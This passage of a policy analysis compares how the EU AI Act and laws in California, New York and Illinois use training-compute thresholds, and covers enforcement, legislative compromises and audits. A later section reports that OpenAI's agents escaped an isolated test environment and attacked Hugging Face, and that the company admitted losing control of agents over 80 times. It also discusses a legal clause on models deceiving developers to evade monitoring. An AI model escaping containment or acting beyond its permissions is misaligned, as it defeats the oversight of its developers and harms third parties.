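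The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so another company could use up to 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it before becoming responsible. A company that can't find out or estimate the original total uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model in the stricter class. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large, and meant the rule mainly for the future.

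The rule leaves a gap near the threshold. Suppose one company uses 0.9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and an unrelated company later adds 0.2 × 10^25. The second company does not become responsible for the model, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's total is below 10^25. On a plain reading of the guidelines, neither would have to notify the Commission, though a single company doing the same work would. The Commission could still designate the finished model if it knew about it.

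These guidelines show developers how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How the threshold survived the politics

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament voted to add requirements for them in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made them famous. That November, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules on the models themselves. They preferred codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The French and German governments worried that strict rules would hold back promising domestic developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

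Negotiators reached a compromise in December that gave all developers of general-purpose models fairly light duties, with heavy ones starting at 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. Most of those companies were American. The three governments also kept codes of practice as a way to comply, though now backed by fines. President Macron criticised the deal within days, but all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

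In Majone's terms, the political constraint was on how the rule could distribute its costs, and the threshold moved most of them away from the companies that the three governments wanted to protect. This was possible only because compute can be counted. If the rule had instead applied to models with "dangerous capabilities", Mistral would not have known whether it was covered.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties on these models took effect on 2 August 2025.

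The Commission later proposed delaying other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the package took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those on AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2028.

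The Omnibus did not change the compute threshold. The Commission's online text of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Articles 51 and 52 have no marks. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models also took effect on its original date. The Omnibus gave makers of generative AI systems already on the market four extra months to add machine-readable labels to their output, a duty unrelated to training compute.

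The reasons for the delay help explain why it did not cover general-purpose models. Legislators cited late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice in place of standards, and they answered to the AI Office rather than to 27 national authorities. Postponing their duties would also have meant suspending rules that had applied for almost a year.

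### Enforcement since August 2026

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's full powers do not yet cover every model above the threshold.

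The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Reports of the size of the unit responsible for the most capable models differ slightly:

- Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report, gives an estimate of about 35, out of some 145 staff in the whole Office.
- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36.
- tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico's, counts 37.
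- The New York Times put the figure at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These 38 people may be the same unit.

Dagens PS suggests the work will probably need more than 150 people, and blames the slow hiring largely on EU salary scales, which can't compete with AI companies' pay. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal. The official who took over in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

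Despite this, the Office acted quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the Office. Developers with models in the stricter class received additional questions about their safety duties.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. The first asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. We can learn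 little about the compute threshold from this second set, because the duty to publish a summary applies to every general-purpose model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Public reports up to early December mention no fine or order to withdraw a model.

The number of models above the threshold is less clear. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would give an official count. Using public information, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. The number is probably much higher now. Even with 30 models, the unit had roughly one official per model, and its officials draft rules and answer questions as well as examine models.

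### Pressure on the AI Office

Some critics say the Commission has been too cautious. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. SaferAI, a campaign group, helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, and its policy lead told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

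Pressure from Washington, by contrast, discourages enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would invite the same response. The New York Times reported in September that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because doing so might harm Europe if other countries did not follow.

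It is also unclear how much of a developer's work the Act covers. During a test in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any rule. The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading of the Act, since they treat a model's life as beginning with pre-training and class serious cyberattacks related to a model as incidents that its developer must report. Only a court or an amendment could settle whether the Act covers such testing.

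Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would let officials see tests as they happen. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) supports better access but argues that it is only a start. Developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices so that officials could compare companies. More staff would help with this problem only if they had information about these choices to compare.

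### Which limit matters most

Difficulty measuring compute has not limited the EU's rule so far. A perfect meter on every chip would settle whether models with totals between about 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25 operations cross the threshold, and might expose a developer that had lied about a larger run. It would make no difference to the leading companies' newest models, which are far above the threshold by any method of counting and whose developers have mostly signed the Code of Practice.

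Judging whether a developer has properly tested a model in the stricter class is technically harder than deciding whether the model belongs there. The European Commission conceded in 2025 that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might reach inconsistent results. The AI Office can't wait for those methods to mature, since a developer may release several models in the meantime.

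Staffing is most likely the main limit on how many models the Office can examine. With 150 specialists instead of about 40, it could evaluate more models under the same law and with the same methods. The shortage is more political than technical. The experts exist, but they work for companies that pay more, and the EU's governments and Parliament control the budget and the salary rules.

Staff alone would not produce a large fine, however, because the commissioners would still have to approve it and accept the risk of American retaliation. After only four months, it is unclear whether they would, and an investigation of this size could easily take longer than that. The deciding constraint on penalties will be political will if the Office finds a serious breach and the Commission then declines to act, or capacity if the Office never finds one because nobody had time to look.

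## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: what was given up to pass them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The 10^26 threshold hardly changed in any of the negotiations. Legislators, governors and companies bargained over what developers above the threshold would have to do and how large a company had to be before the heavier duties applied.

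### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It also covered versions that another company had spent $10 million or more modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began and hire an outside auditor every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The state attorney general would have received their safety plans and could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

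Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 to get it through the Assembly. He removed a penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard that developers had to meet on safety, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Anthropic had asked for a lighter bill the month before. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents had used the perjury penalty to warn, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail when other people misused their products.

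The changes did not win over most of the industry. OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator all opposed the bill, and the San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, former Speaker of the US House, criticised it. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Overriding a veto would have required 54 votes.

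Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He did not claim that developers would struggle to count the operations used in training. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

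Newsom was right that compute is a crude proxy, but that is a reason to cover more or different models. Zvi says in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that of course a lower threshold, or none at all, wouldn't have made Newsom more likely to sign. Better evidence is that exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. An objection to ignoring small developers would have given him more reason to veto SB 53 than SB 1047.

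More charitably, Newsom may have objected to combining a crude threshold with legal liability. A crude threshold does little damage when the duties attached to it are light, since the developer of a harmless large model then only has to do some paperwork. It does more damage when those duties include liability. If the combination was his objection, lighter duties would have met it, and a better measure of risk might have too.

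The political explanations come from outsiders. Transformer argues that Newsom gave in to industry pressure, and it quotes Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media: "He needs money from the tech industry." Steyer was talking about Newsom's coming decision on SB 53, but Newsom had the same donors in 2024. Nobody can check this motive directly, but it fits what changed between the two bills, because Wiener kept the threshold and dropped the liability.

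### How SB 53 shrank

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Transformer notes that the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, but included no serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report and ended one message announcing the new text with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

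In July 2025 an Assembly committee added third-party audits despite objections from technology companies, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The audits were to start in 2030, but they stayed in the bill for less than two months. The same committee's analysis of the final text, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists what Wiener gave up "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, he:

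- dropped the audits
- raised the revenue line for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers, leaving the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations to the legislature
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
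- removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers
- let developers send their assessments of risk from internal use to the state in confidence, as summaries, instead of publishing them.

The final text narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July draft would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft could create a safety risk. The final text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, but a thief who can retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards may not hurt anyone for months. The narrower definition was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

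It is mostly impossible to say who demanded each change. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group. When the paper asked who had wanted which edits, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they could not answer.

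OpenAI's main request, made to Newsom in August 2025, was to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law grants only a small part of this request, by letting state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

The concessions did not satisfy the trade groups. The Assembly's floor analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prints a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They now objected to quarterly reporting, a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and the lack of a 60-day period for fixing violations. These new objections suggest that the defects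 Wiener had fixed were not their main reason for opposing the bill. The concessions may still have won the governor's signature, which mattered more. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law has no equivalent of the EU's guidelines on synthetic data or margins of error. A developer that trained a model with 0.95 × 10^26 operations, and used more to generate a large amount of training text, would have to guess whether California counts the additional operations.

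Any company that trains such a model must publish a short report when it releases it, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The company must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

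Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every three months, these companies send the state a summary of any assessment of such risks from models they use internally.

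The fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can be fined. The penalty clause covers only "large" developers, so a company below the revenue threshold must still report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

### New York's rewrite

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still negotiating SB 53. The New York bill was stricter than the final California law. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required them to report incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

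Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite of the New York bill that copied SB 53 almost word for word, and at first treated it as her best offer, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, and Hochul has used this power actively, according to the New York Law Journal (2025).

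The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back parts of their bill. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. They must also explain in detail how they will "handle" risks, whereas California's law requires them to explain how they "approach" them. The law also creates a state oversight office with the power to write rules. The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases, and the fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

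Hochul's stated reason was partly technical. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the ban, since the act did not say how much risk was unreasonable and no settled test exists. It does not explain the reduction in fines from $30 million to $3 million, because both figures are specific. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

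Large developers must register with the new office and pay a share of its running costs, so it depends less on the legislature for funding than its counterparts in California and Brussels do. In California, the Assembly's analysts expected the Office of Emergency Services to need up to the low millions of dollars a year from the state's general fund.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

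The original RAISE Act had a second definition of a frontier model, which covered distillation. A smaller model trained with the help of a frontier model or its outputs also counted if it had similar abilities and its compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or a fourteenth of the main threshold.

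The clause addressed the gap that distillation also leaves in the EU's threshold, but it was narrower than it seems. According to Mondaq's summary of the act as signed, the duties fell only on a "large developer", defined as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that distilled another company's model for $6 million and did nothing else would have been exempt. The clause mainly stopped large developers from treating their own smaller models as outside the law.

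The RAISE Act's distillation clause was dropped in the 2026 amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, which has no separate rule for distillation. No public account of the negotiations mentions an objection to the clause. It seems to have been dropped because Hochul started from California's text.

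### From compute cost to revenue

New York also began using revenue instead of training costs to decide which companies the law covers. Gounardes and Bores had wanted to keep the cost test because an AI company can raise billions from investors while having almost no revenue. City & State adds that the cost test would have covered Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues.

Under the original act, a start-up with no sales that spent $350 million of its investors' money on a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have been a large developer with every duty. Under the amended act, it must publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it needs no safety framework. A long-established company with $600 million in revenue and a model just over the threshold must meet every requirement.

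The cost test had its own defects. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so the dollar figure was already the higher of the two thresholds. It would also have drifted. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, then after three years the same money would buy:

1.4 × 10^26 ÷ 0.7^3 ≈ 4.1 × 10^26

Outsiders can't easily check what a company spent on training either, whereas accountants already audit its revenue. This is a technical advantage of revenue thresholds, but there is little sign that it persuaded anybody. The experts Newsom had commissioned advised against thresholds based on a company's size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. The trade groups quoted this advice against SB 53 and asked for a law based on a model's risk. TechNet represents large companies, which had an interest in not being the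 only ones covered, but the objection is still valid.

The table compares the bills and laws. SB 1047 never took effect, and the 2026 amendments replaced the first version of the RAISE Act before it took effect.

| Bill or law | Compute threshold | Revenue or cost line | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the cost of the training compute; 30% for repeats |
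| SB 53, California (in force January 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York (as passed June 2025) | 10^26, or distillation costing over $5 million | Compute spending over $100 million | 72 hours | None | $10 million; $30 million for repeats |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended March 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |
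| SB 315, Illinois (signed July 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |

### Why audits passed in Illinois

Illinois adopted most of the other two states' rules and added the audit that California had dropped. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and identifies any serious departures. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

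New York may also have considered requiring audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state initially passed an audit requirement and then quietly removed it. However, a Carnegie Endowment summary of the RAISE Act (2025), written a month after the legislature's vote, mentions no audits, and neither does Mondaq's summary of the text Hochul signed. Legislators had therefore probably removed the requirement before the final vote.

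The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, with the backing of AI companies, according to Governing (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would subject to audits, endorsed the bill. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it, arguing that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards.

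Their support is the clearest difference from California, where only Anthropic publicly backed SB 53. OpenAI had changed its position by June 2026, when it published a plan for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would write the three states' rules into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. A company that wants a single national rule has good reason to support a moderate state law that could serve as the model. However, the plan came out a few days after the Illinois vote, so the link to OpenAI's endorsement is an inference.

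Three other things probably helped. Large developers had been publishing safety frameworks under SB 53 since January, so an auditor would have something to check. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so Governor JB Pritzker risked less than Newsom did by annoying them. The sponsors also accepted amendments. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. The changes addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the audits. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

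### Whether there are enough auditors

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said a group of legislators looked into the supply of auditors before keeping the requirement. He said they found a growing number of small specialist firms, and large international accounting firms that could do the work.

The number of audits will be small. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that SB 53 covered in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Illinois has the same compute and revenue thresholds, so the first round might involve five to ten audits, which a handful of competent firms could manage.

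Finding independent auditors may be harder than finding enough staff. The National Law Review (2026) reports that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. Much of this expertise belongs to people who have worked for the developers or whose firms sell them safety tests. A specialist firm with only two clients would be reluctant to fail either, because it could lose much of its income. The large accounting firms have enough other clients not to depend on the developers, but they have less experience of frontier models, and some of them also sell services to the same technology companies.

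Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the supply of auditors. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and early versions gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A register makes it easier to exclude bad auditors but doesn't increase the number of good ones. The legal protection would have given developers a reason to pay for certification, which could attract more firms to offer it. Illinois creates demand for auditors by making audits compulsory.

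The lack of standards is a more serious limit. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI safety. The NYU Stern Center replies that the audit only tests whether a developer keeps its own published promises, not whether its safeguards are good enough. An auditor can do that without a science of AI safety if the promises are specific, but some are not. The Center quotes one, "we may also solicit external expert input", that a company can satisfy by doing nothing. Because Illinois can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, developers have a reason to write more promises that are this vague.

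### What decided which duties survived

California dropped its audits mainly for political reasons, not because auditors were scarce. Wiener's bill gave the profession until 2030 to prepare, more than four years, while Illinois allowed less than 18 months from Pritzker's signature. The California audits were also meant to check whether developers kept their own promises, so they were not obviously harder to carry out than Illinois's. Even if enough auditors had been available in 2025, the companies would probably still have objected.

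The original fines, which California and New York both cut by a factor of ten, required no new technology. The requirement to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt didn't either, because a developer that discovers a theft can report it the same day. Liability also needed no new technology, because courts already decide whether companies in other industries took reasonable care.

Politics removed New York's ban on unsafe releases, but enforcement might have failed even with a willing governor, because nobody can yet measure a model's risk of causing 100 deaths well enough to say when it becomes unreasonable. Governor Hochul could have asked for a clearer test. Instead, the rewrite she proposed left the ban out. Nobody tried a clearer test, so it is uncertain whether one would have saved the ban.

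The duties that survived in all three states were mostly things that large developers already did. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. If the companies had not already been publishing safety frameworks, they would probably have fought that duty as hard as they fought liability. The compute threshold survived because it was easy to apply and exempted almost every company in each state, which left very few with a reason to lobby against it.

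## The incident California's reporting law did not cover

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was testing two AI models, one of them unreleased, in an environment isolated from the internet. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the models escaped it, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack the same month. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought it was the first time an AI system had carried out such an attack so autonomously.

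OpenAI is one of the few companies that SB 53 clearly covers, yet the attack fell outside the law's reporting duty. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco outlet Mission Local, paraphrases the state's position as being that the attack "didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold". "Threshold" could refer to the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model, or to how serious an event has to be before a developer must report it. The text of the law helps to show which condition the attack did not meet.

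### Which condition the attack failed

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident". Summaries of the law by the firm Goodwin (2025) and in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describe four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
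- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The July attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but nobody is known to have been hurt. It was not a catastrophe under the law either, although legislators had already broadened that definition by lowering the number of deaths required. The July 2025 draft required more than 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), while the law requires more than 50.

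The best argument that OpenAI did have to report rests on the deception clause, which doesn't require an injury. Agents that leave an isolated environment have got around their developer's controls, but the clause applies only if they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and exploiting a flaw in the test environment's software is not obviously deception. The escape would also have to show that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Lawyers could argue either side of both points.

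The attack therefore did not meet the law's condition on the event. It may not have met the condition on the model either, but neither model's training compute is public. Even if one of them had taken 10^27 operations to train, ten times the threshold, OpenAI would not have had to report a loss of control that injured nobody.

Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined an incident by whether it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Its examples included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. That definition would probably have covered the attack if the model had also exceeded SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

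### What the state learned without the law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition under laws much older and more general than the reporting law. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". This is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

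If the figure is right, the state learned of these incidents through an investigation into an attack that was already public. SB 53 was supposed to give the state this kind of information earlier. Under the law's definition, OpenAI would have had to report an escape during testing only if it hurt someone, caused a catastrophe or involved a kind of deception the law specifies. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months. Some of the incidents might have appeared in those, but developers write the summaries themselves.

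Even under a broader definition, reporting would depend on developers noticing what their models do. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report and never has to report an incident it misses.

### Leading models below the threshold

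In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This raises a problem with the other condition, the one on training compute. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported the disclosure on 5 December in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), along with the news that the company had talked to OpenAI about the pace of frontier development.

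The agency's report gives no total for any model and no accounting method. California counts operations from pre-training and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A model that took 0.8 × 10^26 operations in pre-training and 0.3 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning would be above California's threshold, but below it if Anthropic counted only pre-training. "Most" could also mean anything from just over half of the models to nearly all of them. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim, and the company has an interest in how legislators see compute thresholds, which Congress was debating at the time.

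It is plausible, though. By the 6ND formula, a model that uses only 150 billion of its parameters for each token and learns from 60 trillion tokens takes:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25

That leaves almost as much again for reinforcement learning before the model reaches the threshold.

If Anthropic's statement follows California's method of counting, much of SB 53 does not apply to these models. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework as long as it has trained at least one model above 10^26, which the word "most" suggests it has. But it would not have to publish, for these models, the short report that the law requires when a frontier model is released. It would also not have to report an incident involving one of them, even if the incident killed someone, because all four kinds of critical incident in the law involve a frontier model.

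In July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, because the number of models above the threshold can grow quickly while some of the most capable ones stay below it.

### Why a fixed threshold covers less over time

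Better algorithms are the main reason. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach takes, two years later:

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

The actual rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from five months to 14, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. The table shows how these rates would reduce the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

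| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

Efficiency may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If so, efficiency improved more slowly for small developers than the usual estimates suggest. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the capability would need less than a third of the threshold after two years.

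President Biden set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the capability he expected from a model trained with that much compute would need only about 3 × 10^24 operations by December 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

Distillation also reduces the compute a developer needs to train a smaller model. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then distils it into a model with 100 billion parameters, which it trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold.

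Developers can also put compute into running a model instead of training it. A model that works through a problem at length before answering usually does better on hard tasks. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters performs 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. If 1,000 copies each write that much, the total is 2 × 10^20 operations, which is tiny compared with the training run but can greatly affect what the copies accomplish. None of it counts towards the threshold, because the developer isn't training the model.

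### The argument of 2024 in the light of 2026

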